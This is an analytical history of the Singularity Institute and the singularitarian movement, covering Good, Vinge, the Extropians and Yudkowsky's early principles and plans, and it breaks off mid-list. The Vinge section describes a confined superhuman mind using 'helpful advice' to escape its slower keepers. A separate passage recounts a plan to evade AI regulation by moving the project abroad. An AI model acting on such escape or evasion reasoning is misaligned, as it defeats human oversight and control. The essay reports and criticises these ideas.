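# The Singularity Institute and the Singularitarian Movement: Origins, Claims and the Charge of Vagueness

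## What "the Singularity" meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American non-profit, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Institute grew out of a small movement whose members called themselves singularitarians, thought it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence, and worked to bring it about. Colleagues, supporters and potential donors complained for years that the arguments behind this programme were vague, and the Institute spent a good part of its history trying to answer these complaints.

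Some of the trouble was that by the late 1990s people were using "the Singularity", the movement's central term, to mean a date on a graph, a limit on human foresight, or a runaway process in machine design. Most of the underlying ideas came from the statistician I. J. Good and the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who worked in cryptography during the Second World War. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The argument that made the paper famous takes up one paragraph, and most of the paper concerns how brains represent and recall meaning. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

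In this argument, an ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage with this condition, which some later quotations leave out.

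Good had held the idea for some years. In a 1959 report, excerpted in Stafforini's collection of quotations, he wrote of an "explosion" once a machine can design a better machine. He left open whether the result would be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that machines might have feelings.

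Good's 1965 paragraph falls short of the "simple and elegant proof" that James Barrat calls it in a text published by Gizmodo. The first step does follow from the definition, since a machine that beats everyone at everything also beats people at designing machines. But the definition doesn't settle whether the process keeps going. If each improvement lets the machine find one further improvement half as large, the gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds twice the first gain, so they level off. If each improvement leads to another at least as large, the sum has no ceiling. Good needed a premise about this ratio and did not state one. Nearly half a century later, Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identified the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" (what a mind gains by spending its intelligence on becoming more intelligent) as the key issue, and wrote that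 very few people had tried to treat Good's thesis formally.

To his credit, Good gave odds and a deadline. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Later writers mostly start the process at a lower level of ability, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do the full range of human intellectual work. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a process in which an AI improves itself, the improved version improves itself further, and the result far exceeds human ability. Muehlhauser (2012), defending the Institute's version of the thesis, required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans, however long that takes. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to respond to while it happens. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion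 to take decades therefore accepts the explosion but rejects the hard takeoff.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge, a novelist, first published the idea in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, part of which is reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. In his view, this ruined realistic fiction about the far future, and an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In his novel *Across Realtime*, as the Long Now Foundation summarises it, people emerge from isolation to find the rest of humanity gone. They work out that innovations had begun to arrive within months instead of years, then within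 days, before the record stopped.

The word predates Vinge's use of it. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating progress approaching an "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge acknowledged the precedent but thought von Neumann was still referring to ordinary technological progress, while Vinge meant the creation of something smarter than people.

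Vinge set out his reasoning in the 1993 essay, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence might well be easier than building an AI from nothing. He had also hoped it would be safer, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure.

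His case for a runaway rests on speed. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation in the real world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such trials much faster still would differ from humans as much as humans differ from animals. It could also work on creating an even more intelligent successor, in even less time.

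Vinge did not believe that anyone could contain such a mind. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines physically or binding them with strict rules. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thought would pass in about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some years of his own time the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. He expected legal bans to fail for much the same reason.

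Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. He gave the example of a dog's mind running at high speed, where a thousand years of dog thoughts may still not add up to one human insight. The arguments about the runaway and the locked house both concern speed, but his claim that the world beyond the Singularity is too strange to grasp depends on strong superhumanity. Vinge gives little reason to think that fast minds would quickly produce minds of a different kind, and his dog example suggests that speed alone would not be enough.

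Vinge was more exact about dates than his reputation suggests. He wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also described what would happen if he was wrong: hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work, and nothing would ever wake up. In Wired's *Singular Visionary*, an interview that Elon University dates to January 1995, he said fifty years would be enough for the Singularity to happen or for people to learn in detail why it cannot. His 1993 forecast rests largely on the trend in hardware, which is harder to reconcile with his later advice on method. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) told an audience of computing specialists not to trust any trend extrapolation, however sophisticated, but to work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms.

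### Transhumanists and Extropians

Good and Vinge had enthusiastic readers among transhumanists, who hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. The singularitarians first met on the mailing list of the Extropians, a 1990s transhumanist group around the philosopher Max More. *Extropianism* (Munafo, 2025), a personal account by a former sympathiser, lists the Extropians' five principles as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

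"Spontaneous order" is a term from free-market economics for order that arises from many people's separate choices, without a planner. The Extropians were largely libertarian, preferring markets and voluntary association to government and distrusting attempts to direct technology from above. They were also optimists. Munafo presents their outlook as a reply to Thomas Malthus and to Paul Ehrlich's 1968 forecast of mass famine, which Munafo thinks was wrong because it left out technological progress. People with these views could look forward to the Singularity without thinking that anyone had to direct it.

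What they meant by the word varied. Munafo describes a version that starts from world population, which for a long time grew faster than an exponential and fitted the formula

population = C / (K − year),

with C at about 200 billion and K at 2027. As the year approaches K the denominator shrinks towards zero and the formula gives an infinite population. No Extropian expected infinitely many people. They took the date, which roughly matched the average of several other extrapolations, as a sign that some sudden transformation lay ahead. But Munafo also records that by 2014 the expected date had moved to about 2045. Both times it lay some thirty years in the future. A date that recedes about as fast as the calendar advances is weak evidence of a coming event, and suggests that the forecasters' choice of curves and milestones was doing most of the work.

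In *Re: What is the singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2001) reposted to the Extropians' list a letter he had published the year before on how the word had acquired so many senses. Vinge had meant the difficulty of foreseeing a world with minds greater than one's own. Other people then tried to calculate when this would happen by fitting curves. Others asked what would happen afterwards. They noticed that if computing speed doubles every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research, the next doubling should take one year, the one after that six months, then three months. The intervals 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to four years, within which speed would go to infinity. This assumes that only thinking takes time in chip research, and that building factories takes none. Yudkowsky admitted he had speculated along these lines "half-seriously". By his account, people then confused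 this infinity with any other steeply rising graph, including world population, though population has nothing to do with the enhancement of intelligence.

### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky had stopped looking for a single correct meaning of "the Singularity". In a post on the Institute's blog, he sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

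| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict with fair precision when new technologies, AI included, will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
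| Event horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far; once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can predict a superhuman mind, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that technology has made smarter can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, and the ascent quickly reaches superintelligence | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

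Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecast for 2099 based on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Someone who believes in smooth curves can extend this one to 2099 and read off a figure. Kurzweil, an inventor who was also involved in the Institute, dates the Singularity to 2045, according to LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. On that timetable, machines smarter than people would design the chips for the last fifty-four years of the forecast. Someone who accepts the strong event horizon has to reject the figure, because arriving at it requires predicting what those machines would do. Someone who accepts the strong intelligence explosion also has to reject it, because progress would by then have moved to the time scale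 of transistors and far outpaced the old curve.

The strong version of the event horizon claim is the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. To know where Deep Blue will move, one must play at its level. That is true, but a spectator who cannot foresee a single move can still predict who will win. The claim would also have undermined the Institute's purpose. If nobody can foresee anything about the world after superhuman intelligence, nobody has grounds for building that intelligence one way rather than another, and the Institute would have had no basis for trying to influence the outcome.

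Yudkowsky was scornful of a fourth usage, "apocalyptism", in which some crowd of nerds expects some unspecified enormous event. He also objected to an old Extropian list of frequently asked questions, which defined the Singularity as the moment when technological development is at its fastest, just before it slows down. Why should that moment matter, he asked, and what follows from it? A thesis needs premises and a conclusion. (The definition is also hard to reconcile with the population formula, in which the curve never slows down at all.)

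Yudkowsky's own usage had also changed. In the 2000 letter, he said the word "really" meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction, which is close to Vinge's sense. In 2007 he still credited Vinge with the original meaning but aligned himself with Good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later Institute paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, stated that authors after Good had called his intelligence explosion "the Singularity". It cited Kurzweil and Vinge, from whose views Yudkowsky had carefully distinguished the intelligence explosion.

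### Four kinds of vagueness

Yudkowsky's complaint about the Extropian definition was that it had no argument attached. The people who later called the Institute's own case vague often had something else in mind, and an author can cure one kind of vagueness and leave the others untouched. Good gave odds and omitted a premise; Vinge described what would prove him wrong and gave no odds. An argument can lack specificity in at least four ways:

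- Its terms may have no fixed meaning, as when Extropians used "the Singularity" both for a peak in the rate of progress and for a curve that goes to infinity.
- It may lack a premise, as when Good moved from a machine that can design better machines to an unquestionable explosion without assuming anything about how hard each further improvement is to find.
- It may come without probabilities, as when Vinge wrote that he would be "surprised" by a date outside 2005–2030, which a reader could take to mean one chance in five or one in a hundred.
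- It may allow no observation to count against it, as with the claim that the future beyond a certain point is completely unknowable, which fits whatever happens there.

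## 1996–2000: The mailing lists and the Singularitarian Principles

In 1996, Yudkowsky, then a teenager, posted the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online. In a later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he still asks what happens to the doubling of computing speed once AIs do the research. By the start of 2000, he had sketched a design for such an AI, started a mailing list for people who wanted to help, and published a set of principles and a plan with a deadline.

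### From the Extropians' list to SL4

People on the Extropians' list had talked about the Singularity for years without examining it closely. In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson tried to change this by inviting 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen commented, Vinge replied, and the list then held an open discussion for two weeks in September.

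Yudkowsky thought the best objection came from Max More, who was sure that human-level AI would come but doubted that it would jump straight to something drastically smarter. Yudkowsky's answer, in *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), supplies the premise about successive gains that Good had left out. A more intelligent program can make its own code more efficient, and more efficient code produces more intelligence on the same hardware. He called the stage at which these gains stop shrinking the "Transcend Point", and expected a machine to reach it once it understood its own architecture. He didn't expect the machine to stall at the human level, because human-like reasoning at a computer's speed would already be well beyond human. For example, he imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov wondering where to put his queen and checking a million moves in a fraction of a second.

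Yudkowsky also gave a stronger version of More's argument than More had. It was that all humans have roughly the same intelligence, which might mean that minds in general have difficulty getting past that level. He replied that people do not redesign their own brains, so the human level is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign itself. He said several times that More could be right. He thought a seed AI (an AI designed to understand and improve its own design) might stay at the human level for years, but for no more than ten. He had no measurement of how large each successive gain would be, and he called his answers educated guesses.

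In *NOW: What needs doing* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a March post to the Extropians mailing list, Yudkowsky asked for a few million dollars to start a foundation that would turn his AI design into code. The foundation would hire him, ask Silicon Valley's tycoons for funding, and recruit programmers on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He also wanted a restricted mailing list for practical business, and said he would create it himself if nobody had volunteered by Sunday.

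Yudkowsky announced the list on 5 April, in *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), and set the launch for 11 April. He had heard three complaints about the Extropians' list: its members rarely discussed what to do now, none of them had the resources to do it, and too many of their posts were poor. He therefore vetted applicants to the new list, who had to bring time, brains, influence or money. Because singularitarians had more brains than money, he would relax the standards for any millionaire who thought he "might" be interested. *Singularitarians policy* (Yudkowsky, 1999) also allowed silent readers to join, as long as they were trying to bring about the Singularity.

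The charter banned any discussion of whether a future was desirable in principle, and nearly all discussion of ethics and philosophy. Members were to take such questions back to the Extropians. This was a reasonable rule for a working group, but it meant that the people most committed to the Singularity were not supposed to discuss there whether it was desirable.

Another list, SL4, was running by March 2000. That month a member forwarded to it a newspaper article on Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that new technologies could cause something like human extinction within two generations. SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised. Level 0 is the technology ordinary people already live with. Level 1 includes virtual reality, Level 2 medical immortality and space exploration, and Level 3 nanotechnology and human-level AI. Level 4 is the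 Singularity.

In October 2000, Yudkowsky explained that a person's future shock level was supposed to be the highest one they could take in stride. He put New Age believers at about minus 3 because pyramids still impressed them. He noted that almost everyone was by then using the scale to describe what fascinated people instead. The Foresight Institute's notice *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* recommends the scale as a tool of persuasion, since careful wording can move people up a level, but warns that no level is "correct". Someone can be calm about the Singularity and still be wrong about it, and the scale makes it tempting to attribute a critic's doubts to fear. The SL4 list did little to discourage this. *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes it as a "topic focus" list, as opposed to a "free speech" list, and says its members preferred advanced topics to going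 over the basics again.

### The Plan to Singularity

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky told the Extropians in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) that he had published a plan with a target date of 2010. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) is about 400 kilobytes long. The target date was his estimate of how long people had before other technologies became destructive enough to prevent the Singularity, not the date he thought most likely for it. He would have preferred 2005.

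Yudkowsky thought that earlier AI researchers had put their faith in a few simple principles because their computers could run nothing else. He believed a real mind would take an enormous amount of original design, more than any single project could produce. He therefore wanted to release the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read, use and improve. He argued that each brilliant idea attracts more programmers to an open project, while in a closed one it uses up more of the staff's time.

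The AI had to be useful early on to keep attracting volunteers. Investors had lost money on machines meant to replace human experts, so Yudkowsky proposed a more modest AI that would help programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. Because people have a part of the brain for vision but none for code, he expected a machine to have a natural advantage at programming. Companies would adopt the AI to save money and improve it for profit, and the project would benefit from the improvements. His timeline has fourteen stages, from a programming language called Flare to "Transcendence". A non-profit Singularity Institute would run the project, at first with one or two full-time developers, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for most of it.

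Yudkowsky thought the easiest path was a quiet one, without interference from politicians or television programmes about the Singularity, but he doubted it would stay quiet. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought singularitarians should oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them. He suggested that the open-source project could move to Australia or even China.

He assumed that readers of the plan already knew why a Singularity was desirable. The movement's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, which Worley edited, also assumes familiarity with transhumanist ideas.

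By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note to the plan saying that much of it had been obsolete since the Institute's founding in July 2000. A private team would now build the seed AI in three stages, without open source and possibly without an AI industry. He said he had changed the plan because he now understood seed AI better, and he kept the old version as a fallback. But in January 2000 he had written that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding. Such a large change in so little time, without a working system to learn from, suggests that he had little basis for either estimate.

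### Who counted as a singularitarian

The word "singularitarian" is older than the movement. According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Mark Plus coined it but did little with it, and Yudkowsky asked him for it when he decided to build a movement. The coinage is usually dated to 1991. In his Extropian lexicon, More (2001) credited Plus with another new word in June 1991 but had not yet added "singularitarian", so the lexicon is consistent with the date but does not confirm it.

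*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes the older definition of a singularitarian as someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky's definition required singularitarians to want the event and to work for it. It therefore included people who worked for the Singularity but thought it unlikely, and excluded those who were sure it was coming but only waited for it.

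The document is dated 1 January 2000, but the surviving version, 1.0.2, includes revisions up to 19 April 2001. Yudkowsky noticed in October 2000 that the principles needed revising. The passages on Friendly AI, his name for an AI whose goals stay good for humanity as it improves itself, were probably added later, since he turned to that subject only around the time of the Institute's founding. The main argument for building superintelligence quickly doesn't depend on these passages and was probably in the original version.

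In an earlier draft he had tried to make every principle an exact test of membership, but he had to add so many qualifications that most of the principles stopped being interesting. He ended up with four principles that define a singularitarian and five that describe what singularitarians tend to think.

Under the first defining principle, Singularity, he listed what members disagreed about, such as how far the new minds would surpass humans and whether anyone could foresee what came afterwards. He thought these differences shouldn't much affect what people did, so someone who expected fast economic growth to end hunger should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected the whole planet to turn into tiny computers. This allowed people with very different expectations to work together without deciding who was right. But the expectations do call for different actions,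 because someone who expects machines to take the planet apart has a much stronger reason to care what the machines want than someone who expects an economic boom.

"The Singularitarian Principles" scores activism at 25% for helping when the chance arises, 50% for looking for chances, and 80% for planning to create them. The percentages are meant to reflect a person's will and dedication, but Yudkowsky does not explain how to measure either. He admits that for many members, activism might for now consist of waiting for something to do.

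The principle of Ultratechnology requires the Singularity to be a natural event that people cause by technical means. "If you do it by chanting a spell, it's magic," Yudkowsky writes, whereas pressing a button is technology. A brilliant new philosophy doesn't count either, because greater-than-human intelligence has to involve better hardware. Religious people could join the movement if they kept their beliefs out of the engineering.

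Globalism excludes anyone who wants a private Singularity. Yudkowsky describes a woman who believes the first person to upload her mind into a computer will control everything, and who wants to be that person. She is working towards a Singularity, but he calls her a posthumanist, not a singularitarian. He compares the word with "libertarian", which he applies to people who advocate liberty for everyone, whatever their motive, and not to someone who wants liberty only for himself and could be just as happy with a dictatorship. In the same way, a singularitarian could be "in it for the godhood", provided he believed godhood was open to everyone else.

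This principle only required Singularitarians to be willing to share the fate of other people, even if that fate was bad. Yudkowsky would admit someone who expected the Singularity to exterminate humanity, as long as that person expected to die too. The principle also didn't require Singularitarians to consult the rest of humanity. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had called the ethics of leaving out "the average guy" a "somewhat moot" question, on the grounds that everyone would hear about the Singularity sooner or later.

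### Libertarian habits

Yudkowsky traced the movement to transhumanist anarchocapitalism, the view that markets and private agreements should replace the state, and from there to libertarian science fiction. When he announced the *Plan*, his email signature included "Voting for Libertarians".

The principle of Independence comes from this background. Each singularitarian pursues the Singularity as a personal goal and would carry on if all the others died. Yudkowsky says that no one, including Vinge, the Institute and himself, has authority over anyone else. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Alice is not Bob's patron and Carol is not really his employee, because all three are using one another to reach a shared goal. Yudkowsky warned that this might reflect his own philosophy more than the movement's, and that it remained to be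 seen how well it would work. Alice also has good reason to question Bob closely, because if the money is for her own goal, she has to judge for herself whether his plan will achieve it.

Yudkowsky kept the libertarians' distrust of authority and, as the principle of Nonsuppression shows, their hostility to government control of technology. He rejected the private Singularity, and he suspected that the selfish philosophies popular among transhumanists were an overreaction to Communism. He also had less faith than the Extropians in spontaneous order. He counted on volunteers and the profit motive to do much of the work, but he still thought it needed a fourteen-stage timeline.

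### Apotheosis and the authority of intelligence

Yudkowsky calls the best outcome Apotheosis, meaning unlimited life and endless mental growth for every human being. He insists that nobody can promise it, because superintelligent machines might have no particular reason to be fond of people and might break them up for their atoms. He had once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be supremely ethical, and that its ethics would look like kindness to us. In the revised text he calls the first belief "probably true" and the second "unknown", and adds that Friendly AI has made things more complicated. These doubts probably date from the revision.

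Yudkowsky gives his deepest reason for wanting superintelligence under the principle of Intelligence. He calls intelligence the essence of morality, but says he could make this "rather vague statement" more concrete in a dozen ways, all of which would miss the point. There is still an argument behind it. In the previous five years he had learned things without which, he thought, he would have got everything wrong, and he expected that at least as much remained to be discovered. Anyone who accepts this about themselves should expect a much more intelligent mind to find mistakes in their present views, including their moral views.

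The argument is a good reason for modesty, but it does not show that a more intelligent mind would act on better values. A mind could understand human ethics perfectly and still want something else, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. To justify building a superintelligence with this argument, Yudkowsky also had to assume that such a mind would want to do what it found to be right.

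### The argument for speed

Under Solidarity, Yudkowsky writes that humanity's best chance is to create the Singularity as fast as possible. The case for this is spread across the *Principles*, the *Plan* and his posts to the Extropians. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Things cannot stay as they are. In April 1999 Yudkowsky wrote that only two stable outcomes were realistic: either the Singularity happens or someone eventually destroys the planet. If people survive for another thousand years, somebody will build an AI or enhance a brain, whatever the safeguards.
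2. Advanced nanotechnology would lead to a short war across the whole planet. Humanity can therefore only choose whether the superweapon or the superintelligence comes first.
3. The superintelligence is the better choice, because a mind can have a conscience and a weapon cannot.
4. Waiting costs lives. About 150,000 people die every day, and a delay would condemn many people now living to die of old age. All four of Yudkowsky's grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way.
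5. Waiting gains nothing, because a later generation would face the same options. Enforcing a delay would also drive the research underground, probably to rogue states or terrorists.

He considered the possibility that any superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. He thought even this "Shiva-Singularity" might be a goal for humanity to share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless to him than dying of old age or in a war.

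The fifth step carries most of the weight. Let *p* be the chance in any year of a war that kills everyone, *m* the share of people who die each year of other causes, and *g* the chance that a superintelligence built now would turn out well. Let *d* be the amount by which another year of work would raise that chance. If the aim is to bring as many living people as possible through to a good outcome, waiting a year is better when

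(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)(*g* + *d*) > *g*.

At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die each year, or 0.9% of the six billion alive in 2000. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of war is 1% a year and the chance of a good outcome is 50%. Waiting a year is then better if the extra work would raise the chance of a good outcome by about one percentage point. If extra work makes no difference, *d* is zero and going faster is always better. Yudkowsky assumed something close to this when he wrote that delay would not change the fundamental options. That is a natural assumption for someone who expects a superintelligence to work out the right ethics by itself, but someone who thinks its builders have to get its goals right has strong reason to question it.

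The claim about nanotechnology has also held up poorly. The year 2010 passed without a seed AI or a nanotechnological war. Yudkowsky had allowed that both fields might progress more slowly, so the missed date doesn't refute him, but his main reason for hurrying depended on a danger that had not appeared by then. He also acknowledged that if intelligent species tend to produce superintelligence, an earlier superintelligence should have spread across the galaxy, and nobody has seen any sign of one. He could not think of any future for a species like ours, good or bad, that was consistent with that absence.

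### Four reasons not to suppress technology

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would lead to a devastating war, but he gives four reasons for not campaigning to delay it under the principle of Nonsuppression. He later stopped applying the principle to AI.

One reason not to suppress a rival technology comes from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting against the other, but if both do so, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. For every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably someone who loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If they try to sabotage each other, less far-sighted groups will develop both technologies. But a prisoner's dilemma requires both sides to prefer mutual tolerance to mutual suppression, and someone convinced that AI will exterminate humanity would rather see both technologies stopped, if that were possible.

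Yudkowsky's practical objection to suppressing technology was that it isn't possible. If Western democracies banned nanotechnology, he argued, rogue states or terrorists would develop it, just as Hitler or Stalin might have won if the democracies had refused to build nuclear weapons. He did support limiting the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, again citing nuclear weapons. But states limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling materials and equipment, which also slows countries that have not yet built a bomb, so in practice it's hard to support limits on proliferation while opposing all suppression of development.

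He also feared that one ban would lead to others, because any politician persuaded to regulate nanotechnology would soon find the same reasons to regulate AI and brain enhancement. The prediction is plausible, but as an argument against regulating nanotechnology it will persuade only people who already think that regulating AI would be bad.

Yudkowsky's ethical reason is that human beings cannot trust themselves to decide which technologies others may develop. He could not claim to know better than the people working on the dangerous ones, and AI might need hardware that only nanotechnology could provide. Yet the *Plan* rests on such a judgement, that nanotechnology is likely to destroy humanity and AI is the way to prevent it. Yudkowsky could reply that he wanted to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, without coercing the people developing it, and he did compare his principle to the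 anarchocapitalist rule against starting a fight. But a project to build a mind powerful enough to decide what happens next also makes a choice for everyone else.

### The comparison with religion

Critics called the Singularity the "rapture of the nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular writers on AI and robotics, including Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, alongside ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. In both he found people who felt alienated from the present world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and hoped to live there in purified bodies.

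The principle of Apotheosis fits this description well. Yudkowsky lists the evils of the present world, from child abuse to old age, and says he is working to end them all permanently. He looks forward to endless life in a form beyond the human one.

"The Singularitarian Principles" differs from apocalyptic writing in other respects. Apocalyptic writers are confident that God will bring about the end they describe, whereas Yudkowsky called the Singularity "absolutely contingent" and thought it might kill everyone. The principle of globalism also requires singularitarians to expect the same fate as everyone else, not a reward for believing. Yudkowsky thought that ideological differences between humans would not matter at all to forces on that scale.

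He also rejected the role of prophet. When members were debating a new name for the movement in September 2000, one suggested "Eliezerarians". Yudkowsky told him to wash his mouth out with soap, and said that this was not a cult and that he had no authority over any other singularitarian. Minutes later he added that nobody cared what he or Vinge thought unless one of them happened to be right. He did decide who could join the Singularitarian list, but he said in its charter that this did not give him the authority to decide who was a singularitarian.

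*superlative summary* (2007) gives a different reply to the comparison. It lists charges by the critic Dale Carrico, including that talk of an intelligence explosion is "transcendentalizing", with a defender's answers in brackets. The defender argues that critics cannot avoid analysing the substance of the idea, and that it is far better supported than religious claims. He is right on the first point, because Geraci's parallels may explain why the idea appeals to people, but they cannot show whether a machine can redesign itself. The second point depends on arguments like those for a Transcend Point, which Yudkowsky himself had offered as guesses.

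The comparison is more useful as a warning about motives. Yudkowsky wrote that trying to help save the world freed him from the ordinary guilt of a comfortable Westerner, because there was no evil he had to accept as beyond his power. A belief this comforting is attractive whether or not the evidence for it is good. He saw the danger, and wrote that he might be a fanatic but would not be a stupid one, since "That's stupid" would always take priority over ideology. To keep to this, he needed people around him who would question the goal itself, but the charter of the Singularitarian list had sent that discussion elsewhere.

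## 2000–2004: The Institute is founded and turns to Friendly AI

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Institute in Atlanta, Georgia, in late July 2000. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a reposted copy of Wikipedia's article on the Institute, dates the founding to 22 July and names two founders, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates it to 27 July and adds a third founder, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel).

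Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met Yudkowsky on the Extropians' list. The Atkinses funded the foundation Yudkowsky had asked the list for in 1999, though on a much smaller scale. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Research Fellowship rules?*, asked what paperwork he needed to become a research fellow, because several people had advised the Institute not to have employees. He did not expect to start a coding project with several programmers "for a while yet". The Institute gained charitable status in April 2001, which let American donors deduct their gifts from their taxes. According to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a later copy of the Wikipedia article, the Institute operated mainly over the internet at first, on contributions from transhumanists and futurists. It hired its second full-time employee in March 2004.

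The *Timeline* quotes the purpose the Institute gave on Form 990, the annual return of American charities, for 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky was blunter in an exchange that Atkins quoted in September 2000. When a correspondent asked whether the group was there to exercise a belief system, he answered, "We're here to build the superintelligence." He said the purpose of debate was to choose a course of action, and the group's analysis had shown this one to be significantly more promising than any other. Yet the *Timeline* dates his change of plan to September 1, so he was claiming great confidence in a strategy that had only just changed.

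### The seed AI and its programming language

In the January plan, Yudkowsky had named Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, as the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko had done things no human had done before, in fields from game-playing to computer chip design, and Yudkowsky thought that matching it would be enough for the first stages of his project. But Eurisko never redesigned itself into anything close to a human mind. It is evidence that a program can make discoveries, but it provides little evidence about whether each discovery will make the next one easier.

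Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of his 180-kilobyte design, "Coding a Transhuman AI", on 18 May 2000. He told readers that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", although what he had published was only the beginning. He was referring to this design when he said that a better understanding of seed AI had led him to drop the open-source plan.

The Institute did keep one piece of the old plan, the programming language Flare. It launched Flare as an open-source project in July 2001, with Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. The designers called it an "annotative" language and borrowed features from at least eight others, including Python, Java and Lisp. According to the 2005 Wikipedia article, the Institute quietly shelved the project within a year, after concluding that inventing a language to solve AI only showed ignorance of the underlying theory. The *Timeline* dates the official cancellation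 to 2003. In late 2005, the Institute tentatively planned to use C++ or Java when full-scale programming began.

Yudkowsky therefore went back to theory. In April 2002 he released "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a chapter for a collection edited by the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin. He divided a mind into five levels, each built on the one before it: code, the senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. A concept such as "triangular" draws on sensory information, a thought combines several concepts, and deliberation links thoughts to solve a problem. He argued that earlier researchers had tried to build the upper levels without the lower ones. The chapter was more developed than anything else the Institute had published on how to build an AI, but it was still far from a program that anyone could run and test.

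### Why Yudkowsky stopped trusting intelligence to be good

The January plan ended with an AI able to "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky could be comfortable with this because he had expected a superintelligence to be moral simply because it was intelligent. In autobiographical posts that he published in 2008, he reconstructed the argument behind this belief, which he had once been proud of as a "formal" one. It runs roughly as follows:

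1. Either some goals are right for every possible mind, or none are.
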